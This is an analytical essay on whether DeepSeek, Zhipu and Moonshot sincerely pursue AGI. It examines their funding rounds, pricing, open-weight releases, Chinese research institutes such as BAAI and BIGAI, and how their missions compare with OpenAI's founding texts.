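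The best-supported link is staff retention. In the transcript Liang says that DeepSeek's only core interest is to keep its team together, and that if nobody leaves, it will certainly achieve AGI. He is too certain, but researchers who like giving their work away are plausibly more willing to stay at a company that does so. He also says that the share options from the funding round had greatly reduced the risk of people leaving, so money evidently matters to them too.

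### Open weights as a limit on price

Liang limits DeepSeek's gains mainly by releasing open weights. According to the transcript, the company sets its prices so that new equipment pays for itself in ten months, which he equates with a sixfold profit. That figure makes sense if the equipment lasts five years, the lifetime he gives for Nvidia chips, because it would then earn back its price six times. One investor wrote on the screen that this was too profitable, and Liang agreed that prices could go lower.

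Anyone can run an open model and sell access to it, but Liang says other companies cannot match DeepSeek's running costs. They cannot undercut DeepSeek while it makes a sixfold profit, but if it wanted a hundredfold profit, even an inefficient competitor could offer the same model for less. Publishing the weights therefore costs DeepSeek nothing at its present prices, but stops it from raising them very far.

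An analysis that DeepSeek published in February 2025, cited by ChinaTalk, gives some support for the low costs. It reported a theoretical profit of 545% on the cost of running its models, assuming that every user paid full price. That is close to what Liang told the investors. His claim that cheap models serve society is harder to reconcile with his own account of demand. If customers would use almost as much at twice the price, the low price mostly saves them money and brings few new people to AI.

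Liang insists that openness is a matter of conviction as well as business. In 虎嗅网's text, he says Zhipu's open-source policy feels forced, while DeepSeek's is what it really wants. Gelonghui's version replaces Zhipu's name with asterisks. Liang also offers to help competitors, including Zhipu and Moonshot, reproduce DeepSeek's results, and says DeepSeek itself uses the same models it releases. TechNode reports a plan to keep the strongest models open, but the Chinese text qualifies this with 可能 ("probably" or "perhaps"). Liang does not say whether he would publish a model that could build its own successor. ChinaTalk points out that the dangers of AGI never come up in the four-hour meeting.

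### A vision that nobody wrote down

Liang told the investors that twenty years earlier he had admired Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric. He now thinks Welch was wrong about most things but right that a company's vision matters most, and that it lies in how people act, not in a slogan on the wall. He described DeepSeek's vision as great goodwill towards the world and a wish to do something useful. He said nobody had ever written it down and employees might each understand it a little differently. DeepSeek has published a slogan about AGI, however, so the vision is at most unwritten inside the company.

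In the transcript, DeepSeek relies on its vision where other companies use targets and rules. When the whole company has to cooperate, for instance to release V4, people receive tasks from above, which they call 做正事, "doing proper work". Liang wants this to take up no more than half of anyone's time. In the other half, researchers follow their own ideas and use the company's computing power if there is enough. He says that he cannot push through a decision without a consensus, and that he has very limited power to steer that consensus. When an investor mentioned Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, Liang replied that DeepSeek had no model to imitate.

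A loose structure suits research on continual learning, because nobody can predict who will have the idea that makes it work. It is less suitable for a growing company with paying customers. Liang told the investors that many things could no longer move forward without more organisation, and that he was already changing the company's structure. Some departments would get a fairly strict hierarchy, while others would stay loose and flat.

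## Do money and choices match the words?

A founder loses nothing by saying that AGI matters more than profit. The claim is better evidence of belief when the founder gives up money, control or a successful product to act on it. Economists call such a sacrifice a costly signal, because someone without the belief would not find it worth making. The loss must also fall on the founder, so spending investors' money on research is weaker evidence, because the investors bear most of the risk.

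How much a founder gives up matters less than whether a founder who doesn't believe in AGI would have done the same. Suppose a founder who believes in AGI would make a certain choice nine times out of ten, and one who only uses the term to sell shares would make it three times out of ten. Seeing that choice should triple our odds that the founder believes. If both would make it equally often, we learn nothing from it. We learn little from heavy research spending, since any company that sells large models has to keep improving them.

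### DeepSeek: three years without outside money

Of the three companies, DeepSeek has most closely matched its words with its money and choices. In its first three years it took no money from outside investors, and High-Flyer paid for its research and computing, according to 动察Beating's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026). Liang wasn't raising funds in those years, so he could not have been using AGI to attract them. He had also co-founded High-Flyer, so much of the cost fell on him.

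He changed his mind in the spring of 2026, mainly, it seems, because staff were leaving. The technical report on DeepSeek's V4 model marks ten of its nearly 300 authors as having left. A main author of the company's first large model had gone to Tencent, and a core researcher on R1 reportedly joined ByteDance. DeepSeek's employees held share options, but these had no market price to compare with a rival's cash offer, and an outside funding round would give them one. 动察Beating values the new options that DeepSeek set aside for staff at about 17.5 billion yuan.

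The round closed on 16 June at about 51 billion yuan, or 7.5 billion dollars. Chinese reports count money in units of 100 million, which makes tenfold translation errors easy, but the reported contributions confirm this total.

| Investor | Billion yuan, approximately |
|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 |
| Tencent | 10 |
| CATL, a battery maker | 5 |
| NetEase, JD.com, IDG Capital and Monolith | 3 each |
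| Two smaller investment firms | 1.5 each |
| The national AI industry fund | 1 |
| Total | 51 |

Liang's share was therefore about 39%, a little less than the "nearly half" Jiang reported. Before the round he had raised his direct stake from 1% to 34%, and he ended up with 84.29% including indirect holdings, according to DoNews' *DeepSeek融资500亿*. Apart from the national fund, the outside investors got no votes or board seats and had to keep their shares for five years.

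Liang put in 20 billion yuan, although other investors could have filled the round without him. One investor paid a middleman 5 million yuan for an introduction, went to Hangzhou three times without meeting Liang and eventually got the money back. But Liang's money bought shares, and by October new investors were paying a price that made those shares worth roughly a fifth to a quarter more. His purchase shows that he expected DeepSeek to do well and wanted to stay in charge. Control lets him protect AGI research from impatient shareholders, though a founder with quite different plans would want it too.

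The second round, in October, raised about 105.5 billion yuan. The company register supports this figure, since it shows that DeepSeek's registered capital rose by 21.1%, which matches an investment of 105.5 billion at the pre-round valuation of 500 billion that 动察Beating gives. Those figures put the valuation after the round at 605.5 billion, so the widely reported 615.5 billion is probably about 10 billion too high. 郑 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* that the new investors again have no votes. IT之家 puts Liang's remaining stake at about 67.4%.

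State-owned investors supplied 27% of the second round, compared with 2% of the first, according to the technology site 智东西's summary of reporting by The Information. In Momentum Works' translation of the unconfirmed transcript of the May meeting, Liang tells investors that "the government won't give me a single cent". State companies have since put a great deal of money into DeepSeek, but as investors who expect a return.

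### Higher prices and a planned listing

DeepSeek's more recent choices are less distinctive. From January to July 2026 it had revenue of 475 million yuan and a net loss of 715 million. In September Liang told investors that annualised revenue, the recent pace of sales projected over a year, had reached 1 billion dollars, according to Zhang (2026), in *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL*. That is about 560 million yuan a month, more than DeepSeek's total revenue for the first seven months of the year. Either sales grew extraordinarily fast in late summer or the two figures measure different things.

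Liang also told those investors that higher prices had not driven customers away. Raising prices fits badly with his argument in May that a company should limit its own gains, but it fits better with the AGI mission, because DeepSeek needs to pay for computing power. 动察Beating reports that the company plans a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 Huawei chips, although Huawei can supply only about 16,000 at first.

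DeepSeek is also preparing to list its shares in Shanghai and plans to file at the end of 2026. According to the newspaper 第一财经, Liang used to say that he was in no hurry to list and that listing was not his goal. When an investor asked in May how he would balance AGI research against the capital markets, he replied, according to the transcript, that DeepSeek could do both. He said that if technical progress stopped, the company could put everything into selling access to its models, which he thought would be enough to support a listed company. Having a fallback may be sensible even for someone who believes in AGI, but it makes the bet less risky than it sounds.

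### Zhipu: research paid for by customers and shareholders

Zhipu had no hedge fund behind it, and for years it earned most of its revenue by installing models on customers' own machines. This suited state-owned enterprises that did not want their data to leave their own systems. When Zhipu published its prospectus, it had 123 large customers with these installations and about 5,500 that used its models through the cloud, according to AI Proem. Zixuan Li, the manager AI Proem interviewed, described much of the early work as customer service and data processing, or "dirty work".

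The company listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and its first half-year results since then show how quickly the business changed. The table combines figures from AIX财经's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) and 凤凰网科技's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元，同比增长399.7%* (2026). The 2025 figures for revenue and research spending are calculated from the growth rates in those articles.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
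|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 191 million yuan | 954 million yuan |
| Share from installations on customers' machines | 84.8% | 13.5% |
| Share from cloud services | 15.2% | 86.5% |
| Research spending | 1.6 billion yuan | 2.13 billion yuan |
| Net loss | 2.36 billion yuan | 2.07 billion yuan |
| Net loss, adjusted | 1.75 billion yuan | 1.96 billion yuan |

The adjusted loss leaves out share-based pay and changes in the book value of financial instruments, so it is a better measure of how the business is doing. This loss grew even though revenue rose fivefold, because research spending increased by about 540 million yuan and gross profit by only about 160 million.

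Zhipu spent more than eight times its revenue on research in the first half of 2025, and 2.2 times its revenue in the first half of 2026. A company run for quick profit would not do this, but one that hoped to dominate the market for coding assistants might, and most of Zhipu's new demand comes from programming. Its shareholders also bear the losses, and those who bought at the offer price of 116.2 Hong Kong dollars are still well ahead. The shares closed at 1,195 on 31 August, even after falling about 60% from their June peak.

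Tang's "Touch High" letter of July put AGI ahead of short-term income. It would be stronger evidence of Zhipu's priorities if the company had turned down profitable work as a result, but outsiders had not yet seen it give anything up. Annualised revenue from its cloud platform rose from 1 billion dollars in early July to 1.6 billion in August, though two months is too short to judge a change of strategy.

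GLM-130B is a better signal. Zhipu paid to train it and gave it away in 2022, before ChatGPT made investors eager for such models. This shows a serious commitment to research on large models, but it is harder to tell whether anyone at the company then expected them to lead to AGI.

### Moonshot: a mission that investors liked

Yang took a personal risk when he founded Moonshot. His earlier start-up, Recurrent AI, had raised nearly 100 million dollars, and he and his co-founder Zhang Yutao left it in early 2023. Recurrent AI received a stake in Moonshot, but five of Recurrent AI's investors later began arbitration in Hong Kong, Caixin Global reports. They allege that the two men started raising money for Moonshot before obtaining the necessary waivers. The dispute shows that Yang was in a hurry, but it is weaker evidence that he was committed to AGI, because after ChatGPT a new company devoted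 to large models also had far better prospects than the old one.

Unlike DeepSeek, Moonshot has depended on investors from the start. It raised more than $1.3 billion in 2024 from backers including Alibaba and Tencent, and another $500 million at the end of 2025. In May 2026 it raised over $2 billion more, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Its valuation rose from about $8 billion to $50 billion during 2026. Yang owns about 51.8% of the company's Chinese entity, so he has gained more than anyone from that rise.

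Moonshot's annualised revenue was 300 million dollars in June, up from 200 million in April, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). Its valuation of 50 billion dollars is more than 160 times the June revenue. Sales have probably grown since Kimi K3 was released in July, but investors are still paying mostly for what Moonshot may become, and AGI is a large part of what it promises.

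Moonshot has filed confidentially for a listing in Hong Kong. It reportedly hopes to raise 3 billion dollars, or 5 billion according to *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (Constantin, 2026). Once the prospectus is public, it should show how much the company spends on research and how much on winning users for Kimi.

The best evidence on that balance is still Yang's shift from advertising to the K2 model in 2025. But after DeepSeek's success, investors cared more about models than user numbers, so a founder who thought only of the next funding round would have made the same apparent sacrifice.

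### How close the models are to the frontier

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it said that only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were better overall. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. As of late 2026, the best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. Kimi is the strongest of the three companies' model families. In December 2025, Li placed Zhipu in the second tier for everyday use, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

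All three companies are close enough for their ambition to be credible, but we can't judge from this how sincere it is, because a company that only wanted to sell coding agents would also try to build the most capable model it could afford.

### AGI as a way to raise money and hire people

Moonshot's founder, Yang, knew that a company could adjust its story to its audience. Just before he told Overseas Unicorn that AGI and the product were both goals in themselves, he said that the way a company tells its story "depends on investors' mindsets", in ChinaTalk's translation. He added that the relationship between the two goals mattered more to him.

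Liang made a similar point about staff in 2024, saying that the hardest problems attract the most talented people. A company that cannot match the salaries at ByteDance or Tencent can use an AGI mission to compete for those people at little cost.

Much of what the companies have done fits both this reading and sincere belief. Large research budgets produce better products as well as progress towards AGI. Open weights spread knowledge and also bring a lesser-known company customers and prestige. Li told AI Proem that he hoped wide use of Zhipu's open models would make the company famous and lead people to its paid service. Stock-market listings will probably both pay for computing power and make the founders rich.

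The fundraising explanation fits DeepSeek's early years least well. Recruitment could account for the talk of AGI in that period, but not for the billion yuan that High-Flyer spent on its second cluster in 2021, two years before it announced the mission. Even when Liang did ask for money, he said little of what investors usually want to hear. According to a source quoted by Jiang, he told them that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent. That could have been a sales tactic, since investors were competing to get in, but he had said much the same when he wasn't raising money.

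For Moonshot and Zhipu, the two readings are much harder to separate. Yang kept talking about AGI in early 2024 after competitors had stopped, which suggests that he was not just following fashion. But investors gave him more than a billion dollars that year, so the message still appealed to them. Zhipu adopted the term in 2023, when it had become useful to any company raising money.

An AGI mission can constrain a company even if its leaders adopted it for convenience. Researchers who joined to work on AGI may leave if the company turns to ordinary products, and competitors are ready to hire them. This makes the mission hard to abandon, whatever the founder privately believes. But the departures from DeepSeek before its first funding round suggest that the mission alone does not keep everyone, even at the company with the strongest claim to sincerity.

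## Did the ambition grow from Chinese research culture?

Two state-backed institutes in Beijing were working towards AGI before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Tang, who founded Zhipu, led the main project at one of them, and Yang, who founded Moonshot, contributed to it, so both had worked on a very large Chinese model by 2021. Liang belonged to neither institute, but he has argued more directly than either of them that China should do original research on AI. If the ambition to build AGI is Chinese in origin, the evidence should be in the institutes' work and in Liang's arguments.

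### The Beijing Academy and Wu Dao

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) opened on 14 November 2018 with China's science minister and the mayor of Beijing present, according to Peking University's *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* (2018). The city's science commission and Haidian, the university district, launched it to support scientists in the "unexploited field" of cutting-edge AI, according to the Beijing Municipal Government. BAAI similarly writes of exploring "no man's land". Neither description mentions AGI, but by June 2021 the aim was explicit. Du (2021), in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI*, reported from BAAI's annual conference that the academy existed to solve the fundamental problems holding back AGI.

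Its main project was Wu Dao (悟道), a family of large models. Global Times' *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021) translates the name as "an understanding of natural laws". Tang, then the academy's deputy head for academic work, led more than a hundred researchers from Tsinghua, Peking University, Renmin University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI*. Yang co-wrote the 2021 papers on two of the project's techniques, the GLM training method and P-tuning, a way to adapt a finished model to a new task with little compute. Separate branches of Wu Dao handled Chinese text, matched images with words and predicted the structure of proteins.

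The first version of Wu Dao appeared in March 2021. The second, on 1 June, had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3 and 150 billion more than Google's largest model. That number is less impressive than it sounds because Wu Dao 2.0 was a mixture-of-experts model, which divides much of the network into parts called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. Most of its parameters are unused for any given token, whereas GPT-3 uses all of its parameters for every token. Tang admitted in Eye on AI's *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)* (2022), a podcast interview recorded in the second half of 2021, that his team had never compared Wu Dao with GPT-3 because it could not get access to GPT-3.

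The engineering was more original than the headline number. Google's software for mixture-of-experts models needed Google's chips. The Wu Dao team wrote FastMoE, a system that could train such models on ordinary GPUs and on Chinese supercomputers, and gave it away. Tang told Eye on AI that his team had working code for the method before Google's paper came out, but that Google published first. Nothing confirms his account, but this often happens in research.

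The academy's leaders were aiming for AGI, not only useful software. Zhang Hongjiang, its chairman, said at the conference that "the way to artificial general intelligence is big models and big computer", as Du gives it in English. *全球最大智能模型“悟道2.0”在京发布* (Hua, 2021) gives a more careful version in Chinese, calling large models with great computing power 一条可行路径, "one feasible path". Tang said Wu Dao was meant to let machines think like people and to go beyond the Turing test. Huang Tiejun, who ran the academy, thought large models alone would not produce AGI. He planned a second model for physics and a third for the life sciences, and hoped to eventually merge all three.

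Other Chinese laboratories used the same vocabulary, sometimes to mean something less ambitious. In July 2021 the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a 跨模态通用人工智能平台, a "cross-modal general AI platform", according to Huanqiu's *图片、文字、语音都能理解 这个AI平台是“全能”选手* (2021). It could compose a poem and recognise a rocket launch in a video. "General" here seems to mean mainly that one model handled text, speech and images, although the article also presents such models as a step from narrow AI towards general AI.

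For Tang the stronger meaning is clear. He listed "general artificial intelligence" among his research interests in the podcast, about a year before ChatGPT and well before AGI appeared in the Zhipu slides of 2023. He expected machines to beat people at most cognitive tasks within 10 to 20 years, and to become conscious after 50. In his ten-year plan of 2023 he aimed for consciousness much sooner, probably because of ChatGPT, but he had the goal before ChatGPT.

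### Song-Chun Zhu's other road to AGI

The second institute is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). Song-Chun Zhu, an expert on computer vision, founded it after returning to China in September 2020 from 28 years in the United States. CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* describes it as the only Chinese laboratory that openly made AGI its sole mission. In statements to state bodies, Zhu has compared the project to "two bombs, one satellite", China's Cold War programme to develop nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite.

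In the institute's 2026 brochure, Zhu calls AGI both the 初心 (original aspiration) of AI research and its ultimate goal. This is a serious argument against tracing the ambition to OpenAI, because the founders of the field already wanted machines with human-like intelligence in the 1950s. Anyone who studied AI, in China or elsewhere, could have taken the goal from them.

Zhu's method is 小数据、大任务, "small data, big tasks". He wants an agent that needs few examples and can do an unlimited range of things, whereas large language models learn one narrow task from enormous amounts of data. He told Yuan that general AI must also act on its own values and find its own tasks. He described the ability to find tasks as 眼里有活儿, an everyday phrase for people who see what needs doing.

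The design has two parts. One, called U or 理 (principle), represents the state of the world and the laws that govern it. The other, called V or 心 (heart or mind), represents what the agent values. V drives U, so the agent compares the world as it is with what it values and gets its tasks from the difference. An agent that values a clean kitchen would notice spilt milk and fetch a cloth without being asked. The institute's prototype is a virtual girl named Tong Tong. Using a test it designed itself, BIGAI puts her intelligence at the level of a child of five or six.

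Zhu presents this as a Chinese way of thinking about intelligence. 心 and 理 are central terms of Neo-Confucian philosophy, and the institute's motto, 为机器立心 ("to give machines a heart"), adapts a famous line by the eleventh-century philosopher Zhang Zai. Zhu also made a political argument to Yuan, that an American story in which AGI requires vast data, computing power and chips discourages researchers elsewhere and draws investment to the United States, widening the real gap. Chinese companies made this worse in 2023 by rushing out imitations of one another's chatbots. His advice was 你打你的、我打我的, roughly "you fight your way and I'll fight mine", a maxim of Mao's about guerrilla war.

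This is the most distinctively Chinese AGI programme of the period, but it explains little about the three companies, because all of them took the approach Zhu rejects. Zhu sat on the board of BAAI while Tang was a senior manager there, according to Du, and Tang shares his interest in how children's minds develop. Zhu may have influenced Tang's interest in human-like thinking, but it could as easily have come from the psychology Tang cites in his lectures.

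BIGAI isn't purely Chinese either. Zhu was already arguing for "small data for big tasks" when he was at the University of California, Los Angeles. The institute's logo is the character 通, from the Chinese term for AGI, formed partly from the Latin letters A, G and I. The "I" represents Nüwa, the goddess who creates human beings in Chinese myth. One doctoral student recalls in the brochure that he has dreamed of building a truly intelligent robot since secondary school, when he came across *Life 3.0* by the Swedish-American physicist Max Tegmark.

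The brochure also shows what BIGAI means by 通用人工智能, because it gives the international name as "Artificial General Intelligence". CSET's translation of the term as "general purpose AI" in the interview with Zhu therefore looks wrong.

### Liang on imitation and originality

In the July 2024 interview, Yu asked Liang why DeepSeek did only research when most Chinese companies also made applications. Liang answered that Chinese companies had grown used to making money by applying technology that others invented, and that this was not inevitable. He said that as the economy developed, China should become "a contributor instead of freeriding", in ChinaTalk's translation.

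Liang's example was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He said Chinese companies had treated it as something that fell from the sky, waiting at home for better hardware and software to arrive every 18 months, and were now treating the scaling law the same way. Generations of engineers in what he called Western-led technical communities had worked to produce this progress, and China had hardly taken part.

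Liang thought the real gap between Chinese and American AI was between imitation and originality, not the one or two years that people in the industry often cite. A company that copies faster can cut a two-year delay to one, but it will still be waiting for somebody else's next idea. He also had a practical reason for working at the frontier, since original research would give China knowledge that it could not get by copying. He said Nvidia could see the next generation of technology coming because it belonged to a community of Western companies and researchers, while many Chinese chip projects struggled with second-hand information.

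Liang said Chinese companies lacked confidence and did not know how to organise very talented people for research. He did not think money was the obstacle, since ByteDance and Tencent earned plenty. When ChatGPT came out, investors and large technology companies thought the gap was too big and focused on applications. Zhu also talks about confidence, but he blames the American story about AI, while Liang blames habits that Chinese companies formed in thirty years of making money quickly. Zhu wants China to abandon the American approach, but Liang wants to be among its leaders.

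His best evidence was the team behind DeepSeek's V2 model. He said that nobody on it had come back from abroad, and that most were new graduates of top Chinese universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, or people a few years out of university. Liang studied at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. He conceded that the top 50 people in the field might not be in China, but said "perhaps we can train such talents ourselves". Writers have since broadened the claim. Wanning Sun writes in UTS:ACRI's *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?* (2025) that none of his team members had studied overseas, but Liang was speaking only of the V2 team.

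A local team shows that Chinese universities can produce researchers good enough to improve the design of a frontier model. The team's ideas weren't necessarily local, though, because its researchers had read Google's papers on the transformer and could download Meta's models.

Liang sees AGI partly as a matter of national scientific self-respect. He said V2 surprised people in Silicon Valley because a Chinese company was joining their game "as an innovation contributor", though the innovation was quite ordinary by American standards. He said publishing research earns respect, and called open source more a cultural act than a commercial one. He also recalled that when he was growing up in a small city in Guangdong in the 1990s, parents who visited his father, a primary school teacher, thought studying was useless. He expected attitudes to change once people who do difficult research become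 rich and famous, and said China just needed "some examples and a process". A company that helped build AGI would be a very visible example.

This differs somewhat from serving the state. Sun finds no sign in the interviews that Liang wants to be a symbol of nation-building, and reads his remarks as a challenge to other Chinese technology companies. That seems right, since Liang mostly criticizes Chinese habits and says little against America. Tang sounded more national in his 2023 lecture, but he had told Eye on AI that "such kind of science is not for China" but for the whole world.

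Not everyone in China agrees that DeepSeek has moved from imitation to originality. In Liberation Daily's *Mu-ming Poo* (2025), the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo said that the company's R1 model was not a breakthrough "from 0 to 1" but development "from 1 to 100" at unprecedented speed. He meant this as praise, and thought such development might matter more than a breakthrough. But his description is close to the division of labour that Liang wanted to end, in which Americans invent and Chinese companies improve and apply. Poo was comparing R1 with the transformer and with backpropagation, the method used to train networks with many layers, and few of OpenAI's models would meet that standard either.

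### What Chinese researchers say about their own culture

Liang described Chinese research culture as nearly the opposite of bold and interested in distant goals, and so did speakers at the AGI-Next summit in January 2026. We would expect a different description if the ambition to build AGI had grown naturally out of that culture. The summit's moderator, Li Guangmi, asked four panellists how likely it was that a Chinese team would be the world's leading AI company in three to five years.

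| Panellist | Answer | What he thought would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Yao Shunyu, Tencent, formerly of OpenAI | "Quite high" | Chip-making machines, customers willing to pay, more people who take risks |
| Lin Junyang, Alibaba | 20%, which he called very optimistic | Computing power, and who has it to spare for research |
| Yang Qiang, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | No number, but hopeful | China's record of catching up in internet products |
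| Tang Jie, Zhipu | No number | Younger researchers who take risks, and time for them to do so |

Yao explained the problem most clearly. He said people in China still prefer safer work. Pre-training is hard, he said, but once somebody has proved that it works, a Chinese team can be confident of mastering it within months. With long-term memory or continual learning, the same people don't know how to do it or whether it can be done. He also thought Chinese laboratories paid too much attention to rankings, and named DeepSeek as an exception. Yao named OpenAI when the moderator asked which company was most likely to lead the next big change in method.

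Lin attributed some of this caution to money. He said American computing power might be 10 to 100 times greater than China's. He also said that OpenAI and others put a huge part of theirs into next-generation research, while Chinese teams used most of theirs to serve existing customers. A laboratory in that position will choose safe problems even if its researchers are adventurous. Lin thought scarcity might have one advantage, because teams without spare chips have to design their algorithms and hardware systems together.

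Yao's remarks give some reason to doubt that research culture is fixed. He said American laboratories may differ more from one another than from Chinese ones, and he attributed part of the gap to OpenAI starting some of this work in 2022 and Chinese companies in 2023. Tang and Lin both thought younger Chinese researchers were more willing to take risks. Zhang Bo, a senior Tsinghua professor who closed the summit, said he had strongly opposed his students starting businesses until large language models appeared, and now thought the best of them should. He and the panellists were describing a culture that AGI research was changing, which makes it harder to argue that the research grew out of that culture.

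Chinese experts have also disagreed about whether AGI should be the goal. After GPT-4's release, in an exchange translated by ChinaTalk, the computer scientist Li Hang said he expected China to do well by applying AI, as it had with the mobile internet. Zhang Hongjiang of BAAI replied that this time might be different, because the goal was now AGI. A general model can replace specialised products, and he pointed out that some companies went bankrupt each time OpenAI added a feature. Zhang had been talking about general AI since at least 2021, but here he used an American company's success to argue for it.

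### The wish to build AGI and the way to build it

The method came mostly from abroad. Tang told Eye on AI that he had the idea for Wu Dao in 2018, as a plan to train a model on all the world's data, but that the project officially started in September or October 2020, a few months after GPT-3. He described the first of three stages as "we follow GPT-3". Synced's *China's GPT-3?* (2021) also introduced Wu Dao to English readers by reference to GPT-3. A slide in Tsinghua University's *Super intelligence*, one of Tang's decks, mentions an urgent need for a very large model centred on Chinese, which suggests that he wanted a Chinese counterpart to the American models as well as a path to AGI.

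Chinese teams compared their models with American ones even when the languages didn't match. GovAI's *Trends in China's LLMs*, a review of 26 Chinese models, describes how Baidu and the Wu Dao team used machine translation to compare their Chinese image generators with OpenAI's DALL-E. But Huawei compared its Pangu model with a branch of Wu Dao, so by 2021 Chinese laboratories were also beginning to compete with each other.

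Each team added its own inventions to the borrowed method. Tang's group contributed GLM and FastMoE, and DeepSeek contributed its compressed form of attention. But these all improve the transformer, and the belief that larger models would lead towards AGI was already well established in American laboratories.

The wish to build AGI is harder to trace, and its origin differs from founder to founder. Tang has the strongest case for a Chinese origin. He had spent his career at Tsinghua, and in 2021 he was talking about general AI at an academy funded by the Chinese state. Even so, he said in the podcast that he had learned a lot on visits to the United States, and Du found that the academy's leaders could hardly talk for five minutes without mentioning OpenAI. Yang has the weakest case, because he learned to rely on scale at Google before working on Wu Dao.

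Liang is the most interesting case because he trained entirely in China and still rejected much of what he saw in Chinese technology companies. His wish to do original work is a response to Chinese conditions, but it does not explain why he chose AGI, since somebody who wanted China to contribute more to science could have worked on fusion power or new medicines. He chose AGI because he was curious about intelligence and thought it one of the hardest problems available, and he would have had that reason in any country. National self-respect better explains why he wanted DeepSeek to design its own models instead of copying Meta's.

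## Did the founders copy OpenAI?

A Chinese founder could copy four things from OpenAI: its goal of building AGI, its technical method, its organisational structure, and its public story. A founder can copy one without the others. For example, a company can train its models much as OpenAI does but use them only to sell customer service software, or describe itself as OpenAI does but work quite differently.

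### OpenAI's founding texts

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research company. In its announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to develop AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to earn a return. It also promised to encourage its researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world. Donors had committed a billion dollars. OpenAI's founders expected AI to eventually match people at "virtually every intellectual task", and thought the damage it could do was as hard to imagine as the benefits. The announcement does not contain the term AGI, so nobody can have taken the term from it.

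On the day the text appeared, Conn (2015) reproduced it in *OpenAI Announced*. In that copy, OpenAI wants AI to be spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website has only "as possible".

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI also promised that if a careful project with good values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

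Chinese readers probably did not need English to read OpenAI's Charter. A mirror of the Charter page, archived three weeks before ChatGPT came out, has a Chinese translation beside the English, which renders AGI as 通用人工智能. A founder who saw the Chinese term there would have known that it meant more than general-purpose software. This shows only that the founders could have read the Charter.

| | OpenAI, 2015 and 2018 | DeepSeek | Moonshot | Zhipu |
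|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AGI | Systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work | "Human-like" AI (2023); AI that helps build its successor (2026, unconfirmed) | No fixed definition | Average human level across many abilities (Zhang Peng); rudimentary consciousness (Tang, 2023) |
| Benefit to humanity | AGI should benefit everyone | AI that "benefits all of humanity" (High-Flyer, 2023) | Helping civilisation reach its next stage | Science for the whole world (Tang, 2021) |
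| Safety | Research to make AGI safe | Not in the mission statement | Not among Yang's two milestones of 2024 | One of four priorities in 2026 |
| Conduct in a race | Stop competing and help a careful project that is ahead | Help rivals reproduce its results (2026, unconfirmed) | No similar promise known | No similar promise known |
| Openness | Publish most research, but less in future | Open weights | Closed at first, open weights from 2025 | Some models open, others sold only as a service |
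| Profit | Non-profit at first; main duty is to humanity | A company that says it limits its own gains | The product is a goal alongside AGI | A listed company that puts AGI before short-term income |

The wording closest to OpenAI's is High-Flyer's promise in April 2023 to serve AI that "benefits all of humanity". However, the English wording comes from Baptista, and a translator who knows OpenAI's slogan may well have used it. The rest of High-Flyer's sentence, about exploring "the essence of AGI", has no counterpart in the Charter. Baptista also gives readers OpenAI's definition of AGI, but Liang did not use it in either of his interviews, and the other founders did not adopt it. Zhipu's "digital employees" and Liang's hope for a model that does DeepSeek's own research do come fairly close to that definition.

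None of the three companies is known to have copied OpenAI's promise to stop competing, which could have demanded the most of them. Such a promise would fit badly with Tang's letter of July 2026, in which he called anything short of the summit a failure, according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*. The letter also gives safety a prominent place, under the heading "extreme safety governance" in TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). Liang's offer to help competitors comes closest to OpenAI's promise, but sharing results with rivals is much easier than ceasing to compete with them.

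OpenAI has since abandoned the promise too. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, keeps the sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity, but Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, points out that Altman no longer mentions stepping aside. Altman instead expects that OpenAI will sometimes have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. In some respects, then, the Chinese companies resemble OpenAI as it used to be. When Yu interviewed Liang in 2024, she told him that DeepSeek seemed idealistic, like OpenAI in its early days, and asked whether DeepSeek would also stop publishing its models. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said it would not, because a strong technical ecosystem mattered more.

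### The goal: permission more than an idea

People wanted to build human-level AI long before OpenAI existed, and Tang was talking about general AI before ChatGPT. It is therefore hard to show that any of the founders took the goal from OpenAI. But Yang and Liang did see OpenAI as some evidence that a company could reasonably pursue that goal.

Yang told Tencent News in February 2024 that OpenAI had a very bad reputation in 2017 and 2018. He said people in his circle wanted to work at places like Google, and many who talked to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, came away thinking he was crazy or far too sure of himself. But OpenAI had invested early in scaling next-token prediction, which most experts did not believe in, and Yang thought OpenAI had turned out to be right. He concluded that a founder whose dream everyone can easily imagine adds little to what people dream of. This influence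 is more serious than a borrowed slogan because it affects which risks a founder is willing to take.

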